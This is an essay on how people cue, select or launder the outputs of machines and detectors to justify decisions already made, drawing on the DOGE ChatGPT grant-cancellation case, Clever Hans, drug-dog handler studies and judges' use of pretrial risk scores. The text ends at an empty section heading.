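# How people steer or select machine outputs to justify decisions they have already made

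## How an operator can shape what a machine appears to say

People who make decisions about others often consult a machine, such as a drug detector, a risk-scoring tool, a face-matching program or a chatbot. The result is persuasive partly because it seems independent of whoever asked for it. Yet the person who cites the result usually chose when to consult the machine, what to put into it and which results to pass on, and may have made the decision beforehand.

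A federal lawsuit in New York documents one such episode in detail. In the spring of 2025, Justin Fox, a member of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), was looking for grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities, the US agency that funds work in fields such as history and philosophy. The agency's staff had already rated its grants for any connection to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and related subjects, which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox used ChatGPT to produce reasons for linking the grants that staff had marked "N/A" to DEI. He submitted short project descriptions (1,162 of them, according to the exhibit list of ACLS, a federation of scholarly societies and one of the plaintiffs) and asked the same question about each: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The judge, McMahon (2026), found in *Opinion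 and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that Fox never defined DEI in the prompt and did not know what ChatGPT would count as DEI. ChatGPT answered "Yes", with the tag "#DEI", for a history of how the plastics industry pressed cities to rewrite their building codes. Fox testified that the aim was to put more grants "on the road to termination".

Fox was the *operator*, the person who runs or consults a detector, score or model and passes on its result. In other cases the operator is a dog handler, a judge, a police officer or an analyst. The *output* is what the detector or system gives (an alert, a score, a match, a line of text) before anyone interprets or edits it. A *prior decision* is a conclusion or strong suspicion that the operator held before reading the output. *Cueing* means influencing the output, knowingly or not, through signals, inputs, settings or the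 wording of a question. The words "at all" in Fox's prompt are an example, since most work on human culture relates to diversity to some degree. In *selective reporting*, the operator passes on the outputs that support a decision and omits, or never records, those that do not. An *override* is a decision that departs from the output's recommendation, and is not wrong in itself. *Laundering of discretion* means presenting one's own choice as a machine's finding to avoid answering for it.

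### Clever Hans

Operators can give cues without meaning to. The classic demonstration involved Hans, a horse who answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a forefoot in front of crowds in Berlin in 1904. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught him patiently, as one would teach a child. Strangers could question Hans while von Osten was away and still get correct answers, which seemed to rule out a trick. That September, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate signals and found none.

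Pfungst, the psychologist who solved the puzzle, alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did (*Clever Hans*, 1911). When Hans was shown numerals on cards, he tapped the right number in 98% of trials if the questioner knew it and in 8% if no one could see the card. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men repeated each sum knowing the total.

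Pfungst next fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not, so the cue had to be visible. Questioners leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they relaxed and their heads jerked slightly upward, and he stopped. Once Pfungst knew this, he could get any answer he liked. When he asked for three plus four and held still until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered fourteen.

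Pfungst thought it very unlikely that von Osten was a fraud. Von Osten charged no admission, turned down a vaudeville company's offer of at least 30,000 marks a month, and handed the horse over to investigators. His signals also failed in front of large audiences, when a trickster would most have wanted control. This evidence is circumstantial, but Pfungst also found in the laboratory that other people gave similar signals without meaning to. He took the horse's place, tapping with his hand while they concentrated on a number. Of 25 people, 23 made the same kind of involuntary movement, and none of them worked out what he was watching for. Pfungst himself had been giving Hans the signal before he discovered it.

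Beran (2012) concludes from the episode, in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, that whoever knows the right answer should not both ask the question and score the response. A *blind procedure* follows that rule by keeping the operator from knowing the expected or wanted answer. Dog trainers have the same worry about handlers, who may slow down or stop beside the place where they believe the scent is (IAABC Foundation Journal, *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection*). Fox's cue was in writing, where a court could read it, whereas finding the cue Hans responded to took weeks of experiments.

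### Where an operator can intervene

Von Osten's head movements influenced the horse's answer as the horse gave it. An operator can also influence a machine's apparent result before and after it is produced, by deciding whether to consult the machine, what to feed it, how to read an ambiguous result, and whether to change or report that result. Someone, often a supervisor or a vendor, has already decided how to configure the system.

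Configuration includes the alert threshold, the keyword list and the range of permitted answers. Before he met the agency's leaders, Fox had made a spreadsheet with a tab of "Detection Codes" that included "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot". The spreadsheet sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he admitted were subjective. An operator who inherits settings like these can truthfully say he didn't change anything.

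An operator who consults the machine only when already suspicious never gets the outputs that might have cleared someone. A second look at only the grants that staff had marked "N/A" could only add cancellations. The operator also chooses the input. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh worked from brief descriptions in a spreadsheet and did not open the applications. A project on recovering damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses counted as DEI because its description mentioned Jewish thought.

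Von Osten interpreted ambiguous results in his own favor. At first he would accept only small blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen around them. Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful trials, against 24% of the trials in which he certainly had not seen the questioner. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, which raises the "unseen" success rate to about 53% and makes Hans appear to answer on his own. He also blamed stubbornness when Hans insisted that two times two was five.

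An operator can change a result by editing a text, reclassifying an alert, replacing a score or openly overriding the output. Unlike a quiet edit, an open override leaves both the original output and the departure from it visible. At the reporting stage, an operator may run a search several times and file only one result. A log may preserve a prompt or an edit, but a decision not to run a test usually leaves no trace, so records tend to show some kinds of steering far better than others.

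### What steering does to the evidence

How much an output should change anyone's opinion of a claim depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the output if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds that the claim was true before seeing the output by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same and the output is not evidence for or against the claim.

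Suppose a car has a 20% chance of holding drugs, given everything known so far, including whatever made the handler suspicious. The odds are then 1 to 4. A detector that alerts to 90% of cars with drugs and 10% of cars without them is 9 times as likely to alert when drugs are present. An alert therefore multiplies the odds by 9, giving 9 to 4, or a chance of about 69%.

If the handler's suspicion drives the alert, the detector might alert 90% of the time when the handler is suspicious, whether or not the car is loaded. The ratio is then 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the chance that the car is loaded stays at 20%. The handler's suspicion may well be informative, but the 20% already includes it, so treating the alert as new evidence would count the suspicion twice.

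Selective reporting makes an alert weaker evidence even when no one alters the detector. If the operator runs three independent tests with the honest detector and reports any positive, a loaded car will produce at least one alert with probability 1 − 0.1³, or 0.999, and an empty car with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. The ratio of these probabilities falls to about 3.7, and the chance that a car with a reported alert is loaded falls to about 48%. For a thousand such cars, 200 of them loaded, the three procedures compare as follows.

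| What the operator does | Loaded cars with a reported alert | Empty cars with a reported alert | Likelihood ratio | Chance of drugs after a reported alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one test, no cueing | 180 | 80 | 9 | 69% |
| Cues the alert through suspicion | 180 | 720 | 1 | 20% |
| Runs three tests, reports any alert | about 200 | about 217 | 3.7 | 48% |

A judge who hears only that the detector alerted will assume the top row in every case. The concealment can be worse than the average suggests. If exactly one of the three tests was positive, that pattern is nine times as probable for an empty car as for a loaded one, and a full report would have brought the chance down to under 3%. (Repeated tests on one car are rarely fully independent, so in practice the figures will be less tidy.)

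Thai forces used a device with a ratio near 1, a supposed explosives detector called the GT200, to help detain large numbers of alleged insurgents. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand Stop Using Discredited Explosives Detector* (2010) reports that the device found the explosive in 20% of trials in a government test, where guessing would have found it in 25%. If a device responds to nothing, any pattern in where it points comes from chance or from the person holding it.

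### Laundering, deference and honest disagreement

An operator can use a machine's output to deflect blame even when the output is worthless as evidence. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham set five conditions for "agency laundering". A person (1) is morally responsible for some domain, (2) ensures that another process, person or entity helps cause what happens there, (3) ascribes morally relevant qualities to it, such as neutrality or reliability, (4) thereby obscures how much they caused themselves, and (5) so fails to account adequately for events they should answer for.

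Their first example involves no machine. A department chair wants to abolish "phlogiston studies" and has the power to, but wants to avoid a row with the colleagues who teach it. The chair appoints a committee of people known to want it gone, then tells the objectors that the committee decided. This is wrong because it cuts off the colleagues' demand for the chair's real reasons, even if the subject deserved to go. In a variant, any committee would have a majority against phlogiston studies, and the chair delegates out of a commitment to democratic governance. The chair can still foresee the result, but this isn't laundering because the committee is genuine.

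The concept covers more than laundering a decision already made. Rubel and colleagues also apply it to Houston's school district, which dismissed teachers based on a proprietary score and would not recalculate an individual teacher's score, even to correct an error. The district need not have chosen the teachers in advance. They clear the Wisconsin courts of laundering in the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had cited a risk score called COMPAS. They argue that responsibility stays with the judge because the state's supreme court required judges to support any use of such a score with independent factors. This seems a little generous, since a judge who had already decided could list independent factors too. Rubel and colleagues themselves raise the opposite possibility, that the score swayed the judge and the reasons came afterwards. The written explanation might read the same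 in all of these cases.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is the reverse of using a machine only when it agrees. The two can look the same on paper because both leave an unexamined output followed by a matching decision. In the grants case, the court found no "meaningful review" of whether ChatGPT's rationales made sense, in a passage quoted by SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*. Taken alone, that finding could reflect automation bias. The difference shows in how people treat unwelcome outputs. Someone with automation bias accepts a "no" as readily as a "yes", while someone who has already decided rewords the question, runs it again or leaves out the answer. Psychologists test for a milder form of this second behavior, *selective adherence*, which means following a machine's advice more often when it matches what one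 already believes.

Honest experts also depart from a machine's outputs, and sometimes they should, but their reasons do not depend on which result the machine gave. An analyst who knows that a sensor was faulty overnight will discard its negative readings as well as its alerts, and will have no motive to keep the original readings out of the file.

### When a case counts

A case counts as using a machine to justify a prior decision only if the decision came first, the operator or someone working toward the same end shaped or selected the output, and someone offered that output as the reason for the decision. Intent to deceive is not required, because it is a separate question and usually a harder one to prove. Von Osten meets all three conditions. He was convinced that Hans could think, he cued Hans's taps, and he presented them as proof, in all likelihood sincerely.

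The humanities grants are a less clear case. The choice of grants and the wording of the prompt shaped the output. The government offered that output as the explanation, at least after the fact, when it argued in court that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. The evidence that the decisions came before the output is weaker. Fox's testimony establishes a settled aim of finding more grants to cancel, and his list of "Craziest Grants" came before his first meeting with the agency, but neither shows that each project's fate had already been decided. Quite possibly nobody had singled out the project on the history of plastics before ChatGPT returned its "Yes", so the decision to cancel it may have rested partly on that answer.

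## Detection dogs and their handlers

Police officers tend to fetch a dog after something about a car or its driver has already looked wrong, so it is usually clearer than in the grants case that the decision came before the output. "The dogs are mainly used to confirm what we already suspect," Gunnar Fulmer, a handler in Walla Walla, Washington, told NPR. Fulmer said about 99% of deployments end in an alert. In most US states, an alert by a certified dog gives police the right to search a car, while a hunch does not. The alert should have that legal effect only if it depends on what is in the car rather than on what the handler thinks is there.

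### False alerts in a church

The best-known test of handlers' influence used rooms with nothing to find. For *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) recruited 18 handlers and their dogs, all certified to find drugs, explosives or both. They held the searches in a church because it was unlikely ever to have contained either, according to UC Davis Health (2011), part of the university where they worked. Lit was a former detection-dog handler.

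Each team searched four rooms twice, for five minutes at a time. The researchers told the handlers that any room might hold up to three target scents, and that in two of the rooms a piece of red construction paper showed where a scent was. Both statements were false, since the researchers had hidden no drugs or explosives anywhere. One room held only the red paper. Another held hidden decoys, sausages and tennis balls, which might interest a dog but gave the handler no reason for suspicion. In a third, the paper marked where the decoys were hidden. The last room had neither paper nor decoys. An observer who did not know how the rooms differed wrote down every alert that a handler called.

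Every alert was therefore an error. Handlers called 225 alerts in 144 searches, and only 21 searches (15%) had none. One of the 18 teams made no errors. The red paper meant something only to the handlers. According to the trade site AviationPros, they called an alert at it in 32 of 36 searches when it marked nothing and in 30 of 36 when it marked the hidden sausage decoys, but they called only 17 alerts at unmarked decoys.

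However, the average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, so the paper seems mostly to have moved alerts to a particular spot. By the same counts, 146 of the 225 alerts were at places with neither paper nor decoy. Handlers may have called so many because the researchers had told them to expect scents in every room, but the experiment could not test this because it included no room that handlers believed to be empty. The experiment is strong evidence that belief affects where handlers report alerts. The evidence that belief affects whether they report one at all is weaker, and consists mainly of the larger number of clean searches in the rooms without paper.

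The study's main limitation is that handlers called the alerts, and nobody filmed the searches or scored the dogs' behavior separately. When a handler called an alert at the red paper, the dog may have sat down because the handler slowed and stared. It may have sniffed for a moment, which the handler took for an alert, or it may have done nothing. It is impossible to tell from the data whether a dog was cued or its behavior was misreported. Three handlers later admitted that they had openly cued their dogs at the marked spots, according to the *Brief of Amici Curiae* that the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the American Civil Liberties Union filed in a later Supreme Court case. The alert is poor evidence in either case, but better dog training would help only with cueing.

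Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, raise a different objection, that drug or explosive odor may have lingered in the rooms. To keep up the deception, an experimenter had briefly set down a box of marijuana samples and a bag of gunpowder samples inside the door of each room at the start of each testing day, and the researchers ran no trials in rooms where the samples had never been. Lit and her colleagues answered that no dog alerted around the doors where the containers had stood. Some handlers suggested that dogs were responding to saliva left by earlier dogs. Neither stray odor nor saliva explains why the alerts clustered at the red paper.

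Lit wanted to repeat the study with cameras, but trainers and handlers denounced it and would not cooperate. NPR reports that she now calls the study "a real career-ender". Cynthia Otto, who runs a working-dog research center at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that people felt duped. A dog-sport blog, *Is your K9 Nose Work dog working you* (2014), describes a competing study, posted online in 2012, whose title states that handler beliefs do not affect outcomes. According to the blog, false alerts rose with handlers' beliefs in that study too, but not by a statistically significant amount, which is weak support for the title's claim.

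### Handlers who knew how many scents to expect

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, wrote that no one had yet followed up Lit's experiment. Lit had given handlers false information, but they gave theirs true information. Twenty professional teams and 39 from the sport of scent detection searched three areas in the same order. The first two each contained one "hide", a concealed sample of the target odor, and the third contained only plastic gloves as a distraction. The experimenter told half of the handlers nothing about the number of hides, and told the other half that there were exactly two and that one area had none. Handlers learned at once whether each alert was right, but were not told about hides their dogs had missed.

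The two groups did not differ in false alerts, which were common in both. In the empty third room, 40% of professional teams and 51% of sport teams called at least one. Eight sport handlers entered that room having already found both hides and knowing there were only two, and two of these handlers still called an alert.

Knowing the number of hides changed how the sport teams searched. Handlers who had not been told the number spent 69 seconds longer in the empty room than those who had, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. Looking back did not lead to more errors in this experiment, although a dog might do it to get a hint.

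Telling handlers the number of hides is a much weaker manipulation than deceiving them about a location, so this result is not a failed replication. A handler who believes that red paper marks a hide knows where to slow down, where to stare, and when to count a twitch of the dog's head as an alert. Knowing only that there are two hides in three rooms gives no such guidance. The count could also mislead handlers. Half of the professional teams missed the hide in the first room, and 35% missed the one in the second. A handler who had found nothing in the first room, and who knew that exactly one room was empty, would reasonably conclude that it was the first and expect a hide in the third.

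The handlers' survey answers fit this explanation. Those who knew the number reported the same expectation of finding something in the third room as those who did not, so the experiment may never have created the difference in belief it was meant to test. The experiment was also small, with ten professional teams in each group, so even six false-alerting teams in one group and two in the other would not have been a statistically significant difference.

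Unlike Lit, DeChant and colleagues filmed their dogs, but they still defined a false alert as a handler calling one in the wrong place, so the mistake could have been the dog's or the handler's. The video showed that when a professional team missed a hide, the dog had sniffed at it for about 9.5 seconds longer than at a comparable spot nearby. The dogs had apparently noticed something, but either they did not alert clearly or their handlers did not recognize the alert.

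Handing the dog to a neutral stranger would remove the influence of the regular handler's suspicions, but it can also make the dog perform worse. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, a study of nine dogs, the dogs detected significantly fewer targets with an unfamiliar handler, and three did not work for that person at all. Police deploy a particular dog with a particular handler, so a test would have to assess the two together.

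### Alerts on video

Recordings of traffic stops sometimes show the dog's behavior, which Lit's experiment did not. Ensminger and Papet collect several cases. In Nebraska in 2000, a trooper testified that a dog named Robbie had alerted by sniffing more intensely around parts of a car, a change so subtle that perhaps only someone familiar with Robbie would notice. Robbie had been trained to scratch at the strongest source of odor, and he had not scratched. Defense experts said that the trooper could have prompted the sniffing by switching the leash from hand to hand, stopping, and blocking the dog's way. The judge suppressed the evidence, holding that a dog's indication must be objectively observable. In a 2008 Nebraska case, a driver had refused to consent to a search. A defense expert pointed out that the handler raised a hand immediately before the dog sat. After watching the tape, the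 judge agreed that the alert was unreliable.

Other courts have accepted the handler's account. In 2005, the South Dakota Supreme Court upheld a search even though, according to the defense-side brief, the officer admitted to encouraging the alert. A dissenting justice described a dog that paused here and there, never scratched, and nipped briefly at the bumper only after the officer had spoken to it. In 2010, a federal court in Iowa reasoned that a handler could not have cued a dog to the place where drugs were found unless the handler already knew they were there. Ensminger and Papet call this logic incorrect, since handlers can cue dogs to places that hold nothing. A handler who cues a dog toward a suspicious spot will also sometimes be right that it holds drugs.

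Video can show that a handler raised a hand but not why. Andy Falco, a former police handler who now testifies for defendants, told NPR that cueing starts out subconscious and that some handlers later stop resisting it because it is easier. He also cited a financial motive, since some police departments can keep cash they seize after an alert. Intent is easiest to prove when the alert never happened. In 2004, a federal appeals court held that such a lie nullified a suspect's consent to a search. She had consented after hearing that a dog had alerted to her luggage, but no dog had sniffed it.

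### How often alerts lead to drugs

If experiments leave the size of the problem open, records of real searches might help measure it. The Australian state of New South Wales has the fullest records. The NSW Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers Drug Detection Dogs* (2006) covered two years of alerts, mostly to people in public places, and concluded that the dogs were ineffective at detecting drug dealers. AAP's *Renewed call to end festival drug dogs strip searches* reports police figures for the decade to June 2023. Redfern Legal Centre's *The Use of Strip Searches & Drug Dogs in NSW* (2025) and a ministerial answer in NSW Parliament's *Police Drug Enforcement* (2026) provide data on strip searches alone.

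A brief by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the ACLU summarizes a two-day roadblock operation in Florida and the *Chicago Tribune*'s 2011 analysis of suburban traffic stops. The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Bentley* gives the record of one dog, Lex.

| Records | Number of alerts or searches | Share in which police found something |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, review published in 2006 | 10,211 alerts | 26% |
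| New South Wales, all searches after an alert, 2013 to June 2023 | over 94,000 searches | 25% |
| New South Wales, strip searches after an alert, 2014–2023 | 6,716 searches | 40% |
| New South Wales, strip searches after an alert, 2024–2025 | 568 searches | 61% |
| Chicago suburbs, 2007–2009 | not given | 44% (drugs or paraphernalia) |
| Florida roadblocks | 28 alerts | 4% (one arrest) |
| Lex, Illinois | not given | 59% |

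These shares depend on the officers as well as the dogs. Under New South Wales police procedure, an alert alone is not reasonable grounds for a search, and officers must first question and observe the person, so the people they strip-search are a selected group. The rise from 40% to 61% came as strip-searches fell from about 670 a year to 355 in 2024 and 213 in 2025, so it may well reflect more selective officers rather than better dogs. The shares for individual dogs in the ombudsman's review ranged from 7% to 56%, although all the dogs were the same breed and had the same training.

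The share of alerts that turn up drugs also depends on how many of the people or cars sniffed had drugs to begin with. In Florida, police stopped about 1,330 vehicles without singling out suspicious ones, and required a second dog to confirm each alert before a search. If only 1% of those cars held drugs, an uncued dog nine times as likely to alert to a car with drugs as to one without would still be wrong in about 92% of its alerts, so a low share of finds does not by itself prove that handlers cue their dogs. The Florida dogs alerted to only about 2% of the vehicles, which shows that dogs do not alert to everything they sniff.

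In the Chicago figures, alerts to cars with Hispanic drivers led to a find only 27% of the time, against 44% overall, and in one department only 8% of the time. Handlers' prejudice, passed on to the dogs, would produce such a gap. The gap would also appear with an unbiased dog, again nine times as likely to alert to a car with drugs as to one without, if about 4% of the sniffed cars with Hispanic drivers held drugs and 8% of sniffed cars overall did. In that case, the dog would be accurate, but officers might have shown prejudice by having cars with Hispanic drivers sniffed on weaker grounds. The published shares fit both explanations, and telling them apart would take a record of the sniffs that ended without an alert.

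The case of Lex, a drug detection dog, concerned a traffic stop and 15 kilograms of cocaine in a hidden compartment. FEDagent reports that Lex alerted 93% of the times officers called for him, and that police found drugs after 59% of his alerts.

Suppose both figures describe the same set of sniffs. In every 100 sniffs, Lex alerts to 93 cars, and police find drugs in 55 of them and nothing in the other 38. The assumption most favorable to Lex is that the seven cars he passes over are all empty. He then alerts to every car with drugs and to 38 of the 45 without, or 84%. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.84, or about 1.2. The officers who call for Lex are right about 55% of the cars, and his alert raises the chance of drugs to 59%.

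The handlers of Lex, a detection dog, rewarded him every time he alerted, whether or not he was correct (Above the Law, 2015). In *United States v. Bentley*, Wood (2015) wrote of "nagging questions" about such dogs' accuracy, and Above the Law quotes the judge's remark that Lex would have been at the bottom of his class. The appeals court still upheld the search because police had evidence besides the alert.

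### The residual-odor reply

Handlers answer all of these figures by pointing out that a dog responds to odor, which can outlast the drugs. Fulmer told NPR that odor soaks into clothing and the headliners of cars, so an empty car does not prove the dog wrong. Ensminger and Papet cite a Maryland case in which the court discussed dogs that could perhaps detect drugs up to 72 hours after their removal. Searchers may also miss drugs that are there. Some apparent errors are surely correct responses to odor.

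Police in New South Wales count a search as a success if they find drugs or if the person admits recent contact with them. On that basis, a spokeswoman said in InDaily's *‘Obscene’ number of festival body searches due to drug-sniffing dog fail* (2023) that most searches succeed. *False Alerts* (Erowid, 2011), an article critical of drug dogs, takes the underlying numbers from the ombudsman's review. Of the people on whom police found nothing, 60% admitted to some contact with cannabis or to having been where others smoked it. Some of the contact was months old, and in a few cases more than a year. The 60% also needs a comparison with the people whom the dogs ignored. If 60% of them would have said the same, the admissions are no evidence that the dogs had smelled anything.

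When a dog correctly detects odor left by drugs that are now gone, its alert does little to justify a search. The legal question is whether police will probably find drugs now, and for that purpose the alert is a false alarm. Dogs may also respond to lawful products. The NACDL and ACLU brief cites experiments in which drug dogs alerted to methyl benzoate, a chemical that gives street cocaine much of its smell and also occurs in perfume.

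The reply can also excuse any alert, including a cued one. An Arizona trial court saw this problem in a case that reached the appeals court in 2009, in which the dog alerted nearly every time. The judge wrote that if virtually every vehicle carried drugs or their residue, it was hard to see why police needed a dog. Residual odor on the road also could not explain why the dog had alerted falsely during certification. The appeals court upheld the decision to suppress the evidence.

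### What *Florida v. Harris* accepts as proof

The US Supreme Court had to decide which of these records a court should trust. A Florida officer had stopped Clayton Harris twice, and both times a dog named Aldo alerted to the vehicle. One search found ingredients for methamphetamine, but no one showed that Aldo could detect them. The other search found nothing, which the officer attributed to residual odor. He kept field records only when an alert led to an arrest, so the records left out Aldo's failures. Florida's supreme court held that the state had not shown Aldo to be reliable without a fuller record of his work in the field.

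In *Florida v. Harris*, Kagan (2013) reversed that decision for the Supreme Court. Unless the defense offers conflicting evidence, a court can presume that a dog's alert provides probable cause if a bona fide organization has certified the dog after testing it in a controlled setting, or if the dog has recently and successfully completed a training program that tested it. Kagan reasoned that field records may greatly overstate a dog's false alerts, since the dog may have smelled something that officers did not find. In a controlled test, the designers know where the drugs are and can score every response (reprinted in Indiana Courts, 2013).

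That is a sound reason to prefer a test, but it concerns what the designers know, while cueing depends on what the handler knows. A test cannot expose cueing if the handler knows the answers, because cueing will then produce the right ones. If a handler knows which three of ten cars contain drugs, a dog that smells nothing but reads the handler perfectly will get all ten right and be certified. On the road, the same dog will alert to whichever car the handler suspects, and its alerts will have a likelihood ratio of 1.

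Hiding the locations from the handler closes most of this gap, but not if the handler can assume drugs are hidden somewhere. Fred Helfers, a retired police handler who designs certification tests, rolls dice to decide where the drugs go and keeps the locations from everyone in the room. Sometimes there are no drugs in several searches in a row. Helfers told NPR that some new teams failed when this happened because the handlers kept searching the car until, perhaps, they saw something that was not there.

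*Harris* does not require a test of this kind. UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* notes that no one regulates or standardizes drug-dog testing, so programs may vary greatly. An Oregon association kept the locations from handlers and had the people who placed the drugs wear gloves and walk all over the area, but Aldo's handler hid the drugs himself in training and then brought Aldo to find them. Practices also vary among explosives teams. Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from the field*, surveyed and interviewed US handlers of explosives dogs and found that 92% had to certify, yet 44% were unaware of the national standard for training and certifying such dogs. About a quarter used no formal training guide. The handlers asked for practice closer to real work, where targets are rare and distractions common.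 The study did not test whether handlers cued their dogs.

All 18 teams in Lit's study were certified, and 17 of them called alerts in rooms without drugs or explosives. Even a rigorous certificate shows only that a dog can find drugs without help. It doesn't rule out that a handler who already suspected the driver helped the dog during a particular stop. Under *Harris*, the defense can still argue that an officer cued the dog, knowingly or not. To make that argument, a defendant needs a video of the sniff or a record of the alerts that led to nothing, and Aldo's handler had kept no record of those alerts.

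## What court records show when judges depart from risk scores

Courts that use risk scores often keep fuller records than Aldo's handler did. Their files include both the score and the judge's decision, even when the two disagree, and researchers have counted the disagreements across tens of thousands of cases. Judges also have less influence over the output than dog handlers do. Someone else calculates the score, mostly from the defendant's criminal record, so a judge mainly chooses whether to follow it and whether to mention it.

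The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal policy organization, counted dozens of U.S. jurisdictions and at least six entire states that used risk scores before trial, and at least 28 states that used them in sentencing.

### How a score reaches the judge

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial, and on what terms. If the judge sets money bail, the defendant has to put up the money or stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) gives the example of Keith White, who faced drug, gun and traffic charges in Kentucky in 2018. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

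McKay also reproduces the formula that Kentucky used from March 2011 to mid-2013, a list of twelve yes-or-no questions. Another pending case added 7 points. A past failure to appear in court on a felony or misdemeanor, a past misdemeanor conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 points each. A defendant with all four had 13 points, the top of the "moderate" range. One more point, for having no verified means of support, made the case "high risk". A court officer then phoned the judge, who decided within minutes. The officer described the defendant and the alleged offense, and could pass on the risk level but not the points.

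The tools predict moderately well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, cites an analysis of six pretrial tools. Given one defendant who later missed court or reoffended and one who did not, the tools ranked the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A judge who knows something about the defendant that the formula omits may therefore have good reason to disagree with the score.

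### What counts as an override

A risk level predicts a defendant's behavior, but someone must still decide what to recommend to the judge. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. This recommendation covered 90% of cases, but judges had previously forgone money bail in only about a third. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) calculates that a recommendation designed to match existing practice would have applied to scores below 4 instead of below 14. With that cutoff, far fewer of the same decisions would have counted as overrides. Override rates therefore depend partly on how much policymakers want to change judges' decisions, so a high rate does not show that judges reject the predictions.

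The definition of an override also varies. In Kentucky, a judge overrode the recommendation by setting any money bail for a low- or moderate-risk defendant, and had to give a reason, though saying "flight risk" on the phone was enough. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city and classified decisions by whether the defendant was actually released. If a judge set bail for someone the tool recommended releasing, they counted the case as compliance if the defendant paid and as an override if the defendant could not. Some of their overrides may therefore be cases where the judge misjudged what the defendant could afford.

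The Kentucky figure below is an estimate from Albright's results. Angelova and colleagues report the city figures, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the Wisconsin figure.

| Place | Recommendation | What counts as an override | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2011–2013 | No money bail | Judge sets money bail | roughly half |
| Mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020 | Release | Defendant stays in jail | 12% |
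| Mid-Atlantic city, 2016–2020 | Detention | Defendant gets out | 54% |
| Dane County, Wisconsin (trial) | A type of bond | Judge departs from the recommendation | 30% |

### Kentucky and the cost of leniency

In the months after Kentucky's law made the scores mandatory, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, The Intercept (2020) reports. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which used data from more than a million Kentucky cases, found that the law changed the kind of bail judges set but increased releases only slightly. Presumably, some of the people released without paying would otherwise have posted bail. The changes then eroded as judges returned to their old habits. Failures to appear and pretrial crime had also gone up, so some judges may have been reacting to those increases.

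Albright used the same law to ask why judges had responded. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before June 2011, and the law added advice on how to act on it. If the advice mattered only for the information it conveyed, it should have changed their decisions little. Albright examined about 131,000 cases up to June 2013, excluding offenses for which the law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants from whom judges did not require money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

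A narrower comparison covers defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points on the risk score. Before the law, judges already spared those just below the line more often, by 6.5 percentage points, because they carried a milder label and fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is the estimated effect of the recommendation.

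However, the law had also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated the size of this problem at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Judges had apparently used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Adjusting for the other 20% gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Just above the line, 16% of defendants avoided money bail, so the effect is 30% to 40% of that rate.

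Albright attributes this to judges' concern about blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the public can see the judge's mistake, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble. When the legislature recommends release, it shares the blame, which gives judges what a 2024 version of the paper calls "reputational cover". The clearest support comes from people charged with misdemeanors who had no points. Judges could already tell without a formula that these defendants were low risk, yet the share of them who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

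That result makes it hard to argue that the recommendation worked by informing judges, but it does not show that blame was the cause. Judges may have followed the recommendation because a legislature had enacted it, or because following it meant they did not have to state a reason. Albright's other evidence for the blame theory is anecdotal. For example, New York City judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal after a man was released on low bail, contrary to the man's risk assessment, and killed someone.

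If a Kentucky judge already thought a defendant should be released but was afraid to say so, the recommendation let the judge order the release and point to the legislature as justification. This resembles laundering of discretion, but the legislature had reached its own view, like the genuine committee in Rubel and colleagues' example. Albright's data cannot show whether any judge used that view to avoid responsibility, because they record the bail each judge set but not what the judge said about it.

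### Young defendants in Virginia

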